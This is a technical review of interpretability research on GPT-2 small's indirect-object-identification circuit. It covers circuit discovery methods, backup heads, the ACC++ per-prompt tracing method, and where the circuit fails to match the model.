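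Ignoring position can also overrate edges with a small effect at many tokens compared with edges with a large effect at one. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any position, instead of by the sum over positions, changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.6% in the control.

For each name order, the researchers used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to test them, keeping only prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly. They measured how often the circuit and the model had the same most probable next token. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than position-blind ones, and the results for ABBA and BABA were similar. Part of the difference in size comes from how the researchers counted edges, since each edge in a position-blind circuit is counted once at every position.

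The study found that the ABBA and BABA circuits are similar in size and in agreement with the model, but it didn't compare which edges they share, so they may still be different circuits. GPT-2 small answered 92.5% of the ABBA prompts correctly and 87.1% of the BABA prompts, so keeping only the prompts it got right removes more of the BABA set, possibly the prompts on which the model works differently. The lower accuracy on BABA also fits the idea that Miller and colleagues found higher faithfulness there because the model does worse on those prompts, but accuracy and logit difference can vary independently.

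### Different circuits for the same mixture of prompts

A search can return different circuits even when the prompts and the ablation stay the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such cases. They used equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts, all of which GPT-2 small answers correctly. They chose which edges to keep by gradient descent, setting all other edges to zero, and then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. A circuit passed on a prompt if it gave the IO name a higher probability than the S name.

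Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, passed on every prompt but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. Their figures imply about 32,500 possible edges, so two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. The overlap is small but about twice that number, even though the search penalised shared edges.

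The two circuits shared 64.2% of their components. This is also weak evidence of agreement, because each circuit uses roughly 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would share about 54%. Without the penalty, two runs that differed only in their random starting values shared 18.5% of their edges.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are present and active in normal operation, but one of their own tests casts doubt on this. When they removed only the first circuit's edges from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism already at work in the model, it should have kept accuracy well above chance. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are vital to both, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is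 switched off.

The requirement was also weak, because a circuit can rank two names correctly without doing it the way the model does. Chen and colleagues compared two objectives using another search method. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when the search optimized only for the right answer, and 34% when it optimized for matching the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The researchers regard the higher figure as only apparent stability, because the search then also preserves computations unrelated to the task. But it is reasonable to require an explanation of the model to reproduce the model's output.

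They also offer a mathematical argument. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, there can be more possible subsets of edges than noticeably different outputs. In that case, at least two subsets must produce nearly the same output, and under further conditions they can have few edges in common. This shows that two circuits can produce similar outputs, but two bad circuits can do so too. The proof assumes that each circuit's output is also close to the full model's.

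### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues looked for edges that many of their circuits shared and found a circuit with only three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. On its own, it chooses the right name on 86.7% of the mixed prompts.

This is strange because 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover and normally lowers the score of the right answer. The paper doesn't explain how the circuit works, but the edges suggest an explanation. With nothing reaching its queries or keys, the head should attend equally to every token. It lowers the score of the words it attends to, so it should lower the score of the subject's name, which occurs twice, more than that of the indirect object's name, which occurs once. If this is right, the three edges solve the task by a crude count of names that needs no position signal.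 Such a count would fail on prompts that repeat both names, where GPT-2 small usually still succeeds.

In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The paper doesn't explain why removing a second edge lowers accuracy so much when removing the first has already broken the chain.

When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, their search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the mixture. But it still found sparse circuits that worked well when they searched ABBA and BABA prompts separately. They infer that the three edges seem essential only when researchers treat the two orders as one task.

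A simpler possible explanation is that separating the orders makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and always the second in BABA prompts, so a circuit could succeed on either order by copying the name from a fixed place. It needs to detect which name is repeated only when the orders are mixed. Running the ABBA circuit on BABA prompts would reveal this shortcut, because a circuit that relied on it would choose the wrong name. Circuits found with the position-aware method need the same test, though the shortcut is less likely there because the scores come from what the full model does on each prompt, not from training a circuit to succeed.

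### New names and a new order of testing

Chen and colleagues also examined methods that are supposed to give the same result every time. They ran edge attribution patching repeatedly on IOI prompts, changing only the names. The circuits differed, and they overlapped less when the researchers kept more edges. Low-ranked edges probably have similar scores, so a small change can reorder them. The 3.9% change between subsets in the position-aware study indicates that the strongest edges can be much more stable, but that study added up scores differently.

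The researchers treat the names as irrelevant to the task and see the changes as evidence against a single mechanism. But GPT-2 small might process some names differently. Testing this would require comparing repeated samples of the same names with samples of different names. Comparisons between ABBA and BABA are safest when both sets use the same pairs of names.

Another method, ACDC, works backwards through the model and removes one edge at a time. If the output hardly changes, the edge stays out. Heads in the same layer have no natural order, so Chen and colleagues shuffled the order in which ACDC tested them. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, with 174 edges appearing in all of them and 608 in at least one.

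Redundancy may explain part of this. If either of two heads can do the same job, ACDC drops whichever it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the other. Separate runs on ABBA and BABA prompts could therefore select different heads by accident.

### How backup heads hide a removed head's importance

In the IOI circuit, the Backup Name Movers cause this problem by compensating when the Name Movers are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

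To confirm that the backup heads were responsible, the researchers removed the Name Movers again but held the backup heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The ordinary ablation had therefore shown only about a third of the damage, 0.28 out of 0.85.

A backup head can look unimportant in the intact model, since it does little until another head fails. Gong and colleagues therefore score each head $u$ by how much its importance grows after they remove a chosen set $S$:

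$$\text{growth}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - E(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

Each $z$ denotes the model's logits after removing the heads in its subscript, and $E$ measures the size of a change in the logits. If removing $u$ changes the logits by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.6 when $S$ has already been removed, the growth is 0.5.

With the Name Movers as $S$, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score taken from the intact model did so 67% of the time. Some of this success is expected, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by their effect after the same knockout. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, as a control, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backup heads respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular. After removing the Name Movers,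 the researchers also held the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely.

Backup heads can make a comparison between name orders misleading, as another invented example shows:

| | ABBA | BABA |
|---|---|---|
| What a head normally contributes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| What backup heads restore after its removal | 0.9 | 0.2 |
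| Measured effect of removing the head | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The head contributes equally in both name orders, but someone who saw only the last row would conclude that it matters almost only on BABA prompts. The two orders differ here in how the model responds to damage. With the backup heads held at their normal outputs, the drop would be 1.0 in both orders. Conversely, strong repair in both orders can hide a real difference in what a head normally does.

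### Controls for a claim that the circuitry changes

The basic control is to compare the difference between two groups with the difference between random halves of one group. With 1,000 prompts in each order, it could work like this:

1. Split the ABBA prompts at random into two halves of 500, find a circuit in each half, and measure how many edges they share. Repeat this for many splits.
2. Do the same with the BABA prompts.
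3. Find circuits in random sets of 500 ABBA and 500 BABA prompts, and measure the overlap between the two orders in the same way.

Suppose the circuits found on two halves of the prompts with the same name order typically share 80% of their edges. If the circuits for the two different orders share 78%, there is little evidence that the model uses different circuitry for each order. If they share only 50%, sampling alone is unlikely to explain the difference. All the sets of prompts must be the same size, because smaller samples give noisier circuits that overlap less. For a claim about wording, both halves should come from the same template but use different names. Methods with random starting values or an arbitrary testing order also need several runs on identical prompts, to measure how much the circuits vary between runs.

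Comparing random halves can't reveal an error that affects every half in the same way, such as mixing IO with S1 or using replacement prompts that leave the position signal intact. So researchers also need to align tokens by role, use equivalent replacements for both name orders, and repeat the analysis with at least one other ablation. They should report the logit differences of the model and the circuit separately, and repeat any important knockout with the backup heads held at their normal outputs.

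Each group's circuit should also be tested on the other group's prompts, with every component moved to the matching role. If the ABBA circuit works just as well on BABA prompts, the edges missing from the overlap probably make little difference to the task. If it fails, the cause may be different circuitry or a shortcut that works in only one order. Patching the full model between ABBA and BABA prompts can help distinguish these explanations, because it tests what the model's own heads pass on, regardless of which edges a search selected.

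## One circuit traced for each prompt, 2026

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. They compared the circuits only afterwards, so averaging across prompts couldn't hide an effect. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups that matched the two name orders. Many heads appeared in both groups, but some of them received different signals in each group.

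Their method, ACC++, looks for *attention-causal communication*, the signals that make a head attend where it does. It runs the model only once, on the original prompt, so the result can't depend on the choice of a replacement prompt. Backup heads don't interfere because ACC++ never disables any part of the model while it runs.

### Why a head attends to a token

ACC++ starts with one head and one pair of tokens, such as Name Mover 9.9 attending from "to" to "Mary". As before, the attention score is $x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j$, where $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each residual stream when the other is fixed. GPT-2 also adds constants to its queries and keys, which ACC++ accounts for by adding a fixed vector to each stream.

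The query–key matrix $\Omega$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, but queries and keys have only 64 numbers each. Singular value decomposition can therefore split the matrix into 64 terms:

$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ at the attending token with a direction $v_k$ at the token it attends to. The term raises the score when both streams have large values of the same sign along their directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already used such directions to trace the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

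ACC++ then finds which components supply these values. For each earlier component and each direction, the part of the component's output that lies along that direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 has 108 heads, nine MLPs and the embedding before it, which makes about 7,500 candidates.

ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight. Because of softmax, a head can attend more to "Mary" only by attending less to something else, so the ranking has to consider all the tokens. The credit for candidate $q$ is

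$$\text{credit}(q) = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(c_{q,j} - \sum_m c_{q,m}\,p_m(t)\Big)\,dt$$

Here $c_{q,m}$ is what the candidate adds to the score of token $m$, and $p_m(t)$ is the attention weight on $m$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The bracket compares what the candidate adds for the attended token $j$ with what it adds on average. A candidate that raises every score equally gets no credit, since it leaves the attention weights unchanged. The integral runs from equal attention at $t = 0$ to the head's actual attention at $t = 1$.

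Finally, ACC++ removes the candidates in order of rank and recalculates the attention weight after each removal. It stops when the weight falls below 2.5 divided by the number of tokens available to the head. The prompt "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, so equal attention would give each token 0.07, and the threshold is 0.18. Suppose a head attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.60. If removing the first candidate lowers this to 0.35 and removing the second lowers it to 0.15, the search ends, and ACC++ counts those two signals as the causes.

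ACC++ runs this search once for signals at the attending token and once for signals at the tokens the head can attend to. In the second search, it removes a candidate from all of those tokens at once, because a signal can also increase attention to Mary by lowering John's score.

Franco and Crovella (2025) introduced ACC, the predecessor of ACC++, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. ACC replaced softmax with a linear approximation, the score of the attended token minus the average score of the others. ACC++ uses the actual attention weight and finds smaller sets of signals, most of which lie along a single direction.

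### From one head to a circuit

ACC++ traces a whole circuit backward from the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer. For each attention head among them, it finds the signals that cause the head's attention and adds the components that produced those signals to the circuit. It repeats this for each added head until it reaches components with no earlier attention to explain.

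Every edge in such a circuit helps explain where a head attends, so the circuit leaves out two kinds of causes. An MLP can appear as the sender of a signal, but the trace stops there, so the causes of the MLP's output are missing. The trace also doesn't follow the information that a head copies. For S-Inhibition Head 8.6, ACC++ traces what makes the head attend to the second "John", but not which earlier heads wrote the position signal that it copies from there. In the 2022 analysis, the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads influenced the S-Inhibition Heads mainly through that copied information.

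ACC++ also removes each signal completely, including any part that is the same on all IOI prompts. Its circuits may therefore contain constant contributions that patching between two IOI prompts would not detect.

When Franco and colleagues removed the selected signals from the model, IOI performance changed substantially. Removing random signals had a much weaker effect. On the tasks from the 2025 study, the new circuits were smaller than those from ACC but agreed about as well with previously published circuits.

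It is less certain that the singular directions are the right units. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) acknowledge that several studies had assumed without sound justification that such directions match a model's features, and they investigate when and why this happens. If GPT-2 small spread one feature over three directions, a small change in the prompt could alter which of them passed the threshold, and the circuit would seem to change more than the model's computation did.

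### Nodes, edges and directions

The test set had 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of fifteen templates and two name orders. All fifteen templates join the names with "and", as in 2022. Franco and colleagues traced only the prompts that the model answered correctly, so their groups don't cover what it does when it answers incorrectly.

They described each circuit as a set, at three levels of detail. The *node* set contains its heads and MLPs, out of 156 in GPT-2 small. The *edge* set contains its connections, out of 10,296 possible ones. The most detailed set pairs each edge with the singular direction that carries the signal, out of 658,944 possible pairs.

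To compare two circuits, the researchers used the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all items in either set that the two sets don't have in common:

$$d_J(P, Q) = 1 - \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|}$$

The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The table compares two invented circuits, with the number of the singular direction in brackets.

| Level of detail | Circuit P | Circuit Q | Shared | In either | Distance |
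|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, F | 4 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Edges | A→C, B→C, C→D, D→E | A→D, B→D, C→D, D→F | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Edges with directions | A→C (2), B→C (5), C→D (3), D→E (1) | A→D (4), B→D (2), C→D (9), D→F (1) | 0 | 8 | 1.00 |

P and Q use nearly the same components but connect them differently. They share only the connection from C to D, which carries a different signal in each circuit. Comparing edges and the signals they carry would therefore show no overlap, even though comparing only the nodes would make the circuits look similar.

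The researchers grouped the circuits by average linkage clustering, using the distances between all pairs of circuits. This method starts with each circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average. It doesn't use the name order or the template, so any match between the groups and these labels comes from the circuits themselves.

### Two groups in GPT-2 small

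The circuits for GPT-2 small divided cleanly by name order, into ABBA and BABA, but the fifteen templates formed no clear groups. The division was weakest for nodes, clearer for edges and sharpest for edges with directions. This means that the directions depend on name order more consistently than the list of heads does. Larger distances alone would mean little, because adding detail usually makes any two circuits look less alike, even two from the same name order.

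The division is clean, but the gap between the groups is small compared with the variation inside them. The February 2026 version of the paper gives average distances for edges with directions, as a fraction of the average over all pairs of prompts:

| Circuits compared | Relative distance |
|---|---|
| ABBA with ABBA | 0.98 |
| BABA with BABA | 0.96 |
| ABBA with BABA (calculated from the other two) | about 1.03 |
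| Same template, average of the fifteen | 0.94 |

Two circuits for opposite name orders are only about 6% farther apart than two circuits for the same order. The clustering can still separate the orders if a few signals always depend on name order while many others vary from prompt to prompt.

By this measure, wording matters about as much as name order, even though it produced no clear groups. The four templates with the most similar circuits, at 0.85 to 0.91, all mention the object before anyone gives it away, as in "Friends Mary and John found a ring at the school. John gave it to". Three of them end in "it to". The other eleven templates range from 0.94 to 0.99. Averaging over all the templates would hide this difference, and so would describing GPT-2 small as having one circuit for each name order.

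The names also seem to have a large effect. Two templates, both about an argument, have no slot for a place or an object, so prompts from the same template differ only in the names and their order. The circuits for these prompts are still 95% and 96% as far apart as those for any two prompts.

The circuits may differ because GPT-2 small processes different names differently. They may also differ because many signals lie close to the removal threshold, where a slight change in attention determines whether they enter the circuit. Chen and colleagues, using another method, also got different circuits when they changed only the names. Tracing the same prompts at several thresholds would help tell the two explanations apart.

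The difference in circuit size also contributes to the distance. BABA circuits contain 247 edges with directions on average, and ABBA circuits contain 201. Even if a typical ABBA circuit lay entirely inside a typical BABA circuit, their distance would be 0.19.

### Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B

The division by name order depends on the model. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits group mainly by template. In one template, which contains an extra "to" ("were commuting to the station"), head 4.5 also marks the second "to" as the one before the recipient. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, the ABBA and BABA circuits separate only weakly, and two circuits from the same template are hardly more alike than any other two.

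### Different signals into head 9.9

To see what the heads receive in each name order, Franco and colleagues chose a representative circuit for ABBA and another for BABA, each with the smallest average distance to the other circuits in its group. For every head, they added up the incoming signals at the attending token and scaled the sum to a length of one. They compared these sums by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and -1 for opposite ones. They did the same for the signals at the tokens the heads attend to.

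Head 5.9, an Induction Head in the 2022 circuit, receives nearly the same signals at both ends of the connection in ABBA and BABA prompts, so this part of the mechanism appears to be the same for both name orders.

At the attending token, the signals into head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely match those into head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit, so the two heads may do similar work. Comparing only the lists of heads would count them as a difference between the orders. Neither head is among the 26 from 2022, although Ge and colleagues had also found 3.2 important.

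By contrast, Name Mover 9.9 belongs to both circuits and attends to the indirect object in both, but the signals that reach it at "to" have a negative cosine similarity. The similarity is close to zero at the tokens it attends to.

The inputs to head 9.9 in the two name orders have a negative similarity, which means that they partly point in opposite directions. Franco and colleagues describe these inputs as completely different, but unrelated inputs would have a similarity near zero. The negative value fits the "before or after 'and'" features from 2024, whose effect on 9.9 also changes sign between the orders. At least part of the difference could therefore be a single signal that changes sign with name order.

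The near-zero similarity at the other end also has a plausible explanation. The indirect object is the second name in BABA prompts and the first in ABBA prompts, so the head has to identify it by different features, even if the signal it receives at "to" is mostly a reversed version of the same one.

### The second item in a pair

The representative BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads add a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair" to "Kelly", and head 8.6 adds a signal with the same label to the final "to". The two signals match inside head 9.9, so it attends to "Kelly" and copies that name into the prediction. Head 8.6 promotes the indirect object here, as in Kissane and colleagues' account of BABA prompts.

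In the ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, "Justin", which comes before any sign of a pair. Head 0.9 produces the signals at "Justin", which have a vaguer label, "structural or sequence-completing token". Heads 0.11 and 1.9 produce similar signals. At the final "to", head 8.6 adds a signal for tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element in a parallel structure.

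Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small has at least two ways of recognising parallel structure. One identifies the second member of a pair, and the other matches items between lists more generally. Ge and colleagues had described a similar asymmetry between the two name orders.

Other evidence supports a signal for the second item. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) reports a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 that represents the positions of items in a list. Moving the activations through this subspace selects different items. The paper also relies on singular directions, so it doesn't test that assumption independently, but it shows that an item's position in a list can determine what GPT-2 inhibits. A signal for "second" in a pair of names could be a special case of this.

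In both representative prompts, the MLPs in layers 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 mark the indirect object as a proper noun. In the ABBA prompt, a matching signal at "to" makes heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend more to "Justin". The proper-noun signal works similarly in the BABA prompt, but there the signal from the first MLP also helps direct the heads that mark "Kelly" as the second item.

### Two prompts that differ in more than name order

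Comparing these two prompts can't isolate the effect of name order, because they also differ in template, names, places, objects and number of sentences (two versus one). Any of these differences could change what reaches head 9.9, and the average distances suggest that templates and names do affect the circuits.

A better comparison would be between the circuits traced for "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and for the same prompt with the first two names swapped. Repeating this with many sentences would show how often the signals into head 9.9 have a negative similarity when only the name order changes. Comparing two ABBA prompts with different wording would provide a baseline. If their signals into head 9.9 also differed strongly, the contrast between the two representative circuits would be weak evidence about name order.

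Choosing a central circuit from each group doesn't remove this problem. The representative has the smallest average distance to the rest of its group, but circuits within a group vary so much that it may resemble many of them only slightly. The clustering used the circuits of all correctly answered prompts, so it is broader evidence that the orders differ, but the explanation of how they differ depends mainly on two prompts.

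### Labels written by language models

No person wrote the labels for the signals. Franco and colleagues adapted an automatic procedure that other researchers had developed for sparse autoencoder features:

1. Search a collection of ordinary text for the pairs of tokens on which a signal acts most strongly.
2. Give these passages to the language model DeepSeek-R1, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
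3. Give the description to another language model, Gemma 3 27B, along with 20 strongly activating passages and 20 random ones, and ask it which passages fit.
4. Count the signal as interpretable if the second model accepts the strongly activating passages more often than the random ones, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain.

The researchers applied this procedure to 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, and 63% passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Because there are so many signals, the test limits the expected share of false passes to 5%. The researchers say the test separates signal from noise but doesn't fully measure how good a description is.

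A fairly vague description can pass. For GPT-2 small, median recall was 0.85 and median precision was 0.68. At these values, the second model would accept 17 of the 20 strongly activating passages but also about 8 of the 20 random ones. A label such as "structural or sequence-completing token" could fit many passages without describing what the signal does in an IOI prompt.

The procedure looks for token pairs in which a signal directly supports attention to a particular token. The February version of the paper warns that this may miss signals that work by suppressing a competing token. Suppression could matter especially in ABBA prompts, where Kissane and colleagues found that head 9.9 avoids the name after "and". The labels for ABBA may be vaguer partly because the procedure is worse at describing suppression, and not only because the model relies on more general cues.

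The researchers also used Claude, a language model, to reduce the labelled traces to the most important paths before presenting them. They advise readers to treat the automatic interpretations as suggestive rather than authoritative.

The researchers calculated the negative similarity at head 9.9 directly from the signals, so it doesn't depend on any of these labels. The meaning of those signals is less certain. If the "second item" account is right, removing only the signals with that label from "Kelly" should make head 9.9 attend less to that name. Tracing prompts without "and" would show whether the signal depends on that word.

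### How the same heads form different circuits

Nainani and colleagues found that circuits for prompts with a repeated indirect object could reuse all 26 heads of the 2022 circuit, while ACC++ found separate groups of circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts. These results are compatible because they describe the circuits at different levels of detail. Circuits with the same heads can have different connections, and even those with the same connections can carry different signals.

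In GPT-2 small, for example, head 9.9 is the same node in both name orders and has the same role, attending to the indirect object and copying the name. But the combination of signals that directs it there differs between the orders. A list of heads omits this difference, and a list of edges shows only the part that comes from different senders. If head 8.6 sends 9.9 one signal in ABBA and another in BABA, both orders still have an edge from 8.6 to 9.9.

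The researchers found a similar pattern across languages when they gave Gemma-2 2B the IOI task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Most of the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages, but the circuits grouped by language when the comparison also included directions.

Even the most detailed sets record only whether a signal uses an edge and a direction, and omit the signal's sign, its strength and the token at which it acts. If head 8.6 sent 9.9 a positive value along one direction in BABA prompts and a negative value along the same direction in ABBA prompts, both circuits would contain the same item, and the change of sign would not affect the Jaccard distance. The clustering could therefore miss the reversal that the cosine similarity shows.

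The distances can also exaggerate a difference. If one head sends information to 9.9 in ABBA prompts and another head sends it the same information in BABA prompts, the sets contain different edges. Exchanging individual signals between ABBA and BABA prompts, as Wang and colleagues did with the S-Inhibition outputs as a whole, would show whether the different edges carry interchangeable information.

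## Names and prompts on which the model or the circuit fails, 2024–2026

Circuits traced for single prompts varied even when only the names and their order changed. A name could affect how well GPT-2 small performs the task or which heads it uses, and either effect could occur without the other. For example, the model might use the same heads for two names and still get different scores because it assigns one of them a higher probability in any sentence.

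Models can score about equally on IOI without using the same heads. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small with five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in their random seed. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. The researchers then replaced head outputs with those from another prompt to find the fewest heads that could carry over that prompt's answer. This took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models.

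### Changing only the names

A clean test fixes the template, name order, place and object, and changes only the names. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) contains a suitable design, though it uses it to study how models respond to damage. It fills one IOI template twice, with the two names exchanged, and both times measures the logit of name A minus the logit of name B. In ABBA order, such a pair could be:

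- After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- After John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

"Mary" is right in the first prompt and "John" in the second. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in the two prompts, they split into two parts:

$$D_1 = b + t, \qquad D_2 = b - t$$

Here $t$ is the response to the roles in the sentence and $b$ is a preference for "Mary" regardless of role. If $D_1$ is 4.5 and $D_2$ is -2.5, then $t$ is 3.5 and $b$ is 1.0, and the model gets both prompts right. If $t$ were 0.8 and $b$ stayed the same, $D_1$ and $D_2$ would be 1.8 and 0.2, and the model would favor "Mary" in both prompts. A name can therefore cause errors because the model favors or disfavors it in general, or because the model responds less strongly to its role.

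Testing every pair of the 100 names from 2022, with each name in both roles, takes 9,900 prompts for one template in one order. Repeating the test in the other order and in other templates would show whether the same names fail everywhere. To find out whether names change which heads contribute to the answer, researchers could measure each head's contribution for each pair of names. As a baseline, they could measure how much the contributions vary when the names stay the same and only the places and objects change.

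### Names that GPT-2 small gets wrong

The most direct test of performance by name is *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a post written up in the summer of 2024. It runs GPT-2 small on all possible inputs and finds that the model fails for a noticeable fraction of the original names. The summary says, "For Lisa, GPT-2 does not do IOI," and the post also mentions "Katie".

Average accuracy could easily be 99% despite such a name, because each of the 100 names is the indirect object in only 1% of all possible prompts. But GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in only 0.7% of the 2022 prompts, which is less than the 1% expected if it failed every time one particular name was the indirect object. "Lisa" can therefore hardly fail in every prompt if success only means outscoring the other name, though it could still fail in a large share of them, or fail more often under a stricter definition of success.

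These results measure only how well the model performs, so they don't show whether it uses different heads on the names where it fails. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that a proper-noun signal helps heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend to a name. That signal could be weaker on some names, which would make the same two heads attend to them less. Comparing its strength on "Lisa" and on names where the model rarely fails would test this.

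### Where the circuit departs furthest from the model

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for prompts on which the 2022 circuit behaves least like GPT-2 small. They ranked prompts by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities $M_k$ and the circuit's, $C_k$:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_k M_k \ln \frac{M_k}{C_k}$$

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If only two words were possible, and the model gave them 0.9 and 0.1 while the circuit gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the value would be 1.76. Because the sum covers the whole vocabulary, a circuit can score badly by promoting a word such as "them", even if it ranks the two names correctly.

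The researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from a second prompt. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, for a million pairs. In another run of a million pairs, each replacement prompt had the same place and object as the ordinary prompt.

| Gap between circuit and model | Any place and object | Same place and object |
|---|---|---|
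| Mean | 5.15 | 0.59 |
| Standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.53 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 2.49 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 8.83 |
| Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | 5.6 | 15.5 |

When the places and objects match, the circuit is usually close to the model, but in the worst case it is very far off. Letting the place and object differ makes the average gap nearly nine times as large. The three-step algorithm does not use either word, so components outside the circuit probably pass on information about them that affects the output. The printed examples from the two runs also differ in wording, which may explain part of the increase.

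The ten worst pairs from the first run contain only six different prompts. One prompt, "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", appears four times. The object is a kiss in four pairs, a basketball in four and a necklace in two. The researchers emphasise the romantic objects, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit stay inactive until such an object appears. When they grouped all the prompts by object, the results for "kiss" and "necklace" were especially bad at the highest percentiles.

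The million pairs behind this pattern reuse a small set of prompts. Each of the eight objects has only about 125 different prompts, and each prompt occurs in 1,000 pairs. The worst 0.1% of an object's pairs is about 125 pairs, so one unusual prompt could supply them all. The circuit may therefore fail on only a few of the prompts about kisses. "Basketball", which is not a romantic word, is also as common as "kiss" among the ten worst.

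In all ten pairs, the indirect object has a typically female name, the subject has a typically male one, and the replacement prompt contains only typically male names. The circuit's top answer is "them" in eight of the ten. Information about gender could be entering through the replaced activations, but in the run with matching places and objects, only three of the ten worst pairs have an indirect object with a typically female name.

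For all ten pairs in that second list, the model predicts the right name but the circuit predicts the subject's name. "Rachel" is the subject in four of them, which is weak evidence by itself but makes the name worth testing. The replacement prompt explains some of the other cases. For "Stephen and Jacob", it began with "Jacob and Kelly", which put Jacob, the wrong answer, in the position of Stephen, the right one. Three of the ten pairs have this problem, so their errors may come from the test rather than the circuit.

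All twenty printed prompts name the indirect object first, and each list uses a single template, so we can't tell from them whether name order or template affects the worst cases.

### The model's own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues studied prompts on which GPT-2 small itself prefers the wrong name, unlike those in the second list, where the model was right and the circuit was wrong. They generated 60,000 prompts from fifteen templates in both name orders and split them by name pair into one set of 42,584 prompts, with 463 errors, and another of 17,416, with 177 errors. The overall error rate was 1.1%.

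When the data is split by pair, "Mary and John", in either order, appears in only one part, but "Mary" can appear in both parts with different partners. The split guards against a circuit that fits particular pairs, but it doesn't test the circuit on names that the search didn't use.

The 2022 circuit repeats few of GPT-2 small's errors. On a further 26,000 held-out prompts, the model made 225 mistakes, and the circuit made the same choice in 14.2% of them. It chose the right name in the other 85.8%, which counts against it as an explanation of the model. It agreed with 99.3% of the model's correct choices.

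The model's errors tend to have small margins, so even a slight difference between the circuit and the model could reverse them. To test whether this explains why the circuit reproduces fewer errors than correct choices, Zhang and colleagues used another set of prompts and paired each error with a correct choice the model made by a similar margin. The circuit reproduced 94.9% of those correct choices but only 14.8% of the errors, so small margins don't explain the gap.

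Using activations from another prompt instead of averages raised the share of errors that the circuit repeated to about 40%. This isn't clearly an improvement, because the circuit then also reversed 28.7% of the correct choices with similar margins, so some of the repeated errors were probably accidents.

To find what was missing, the researchers searched for heads to add at particular token positions. At each step they did the following:

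1. Estimate from gradients which of 3,574 possible additions would help most.
2. Test the best candidates exactly, alone and in combination, on all 42,584 prompts in the larger part.
3. Keep the combination that repeats the most errors, with penalties for losing correct choices and for adding many outputs.

The researchers used the smaller part to choose the final set, which adds 63 combinations of a head and a position. On the 26,000 held-out prompts, the larger circuit repeated 75.1% of the errors and 98.9% of the correct choices. It repeated 137 more errors than the original circuit but lost 106 correct choices. On a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, the loss of correct choices was about twice as large, at 0.85 percentage points, above the limit of 0.5 they had set.

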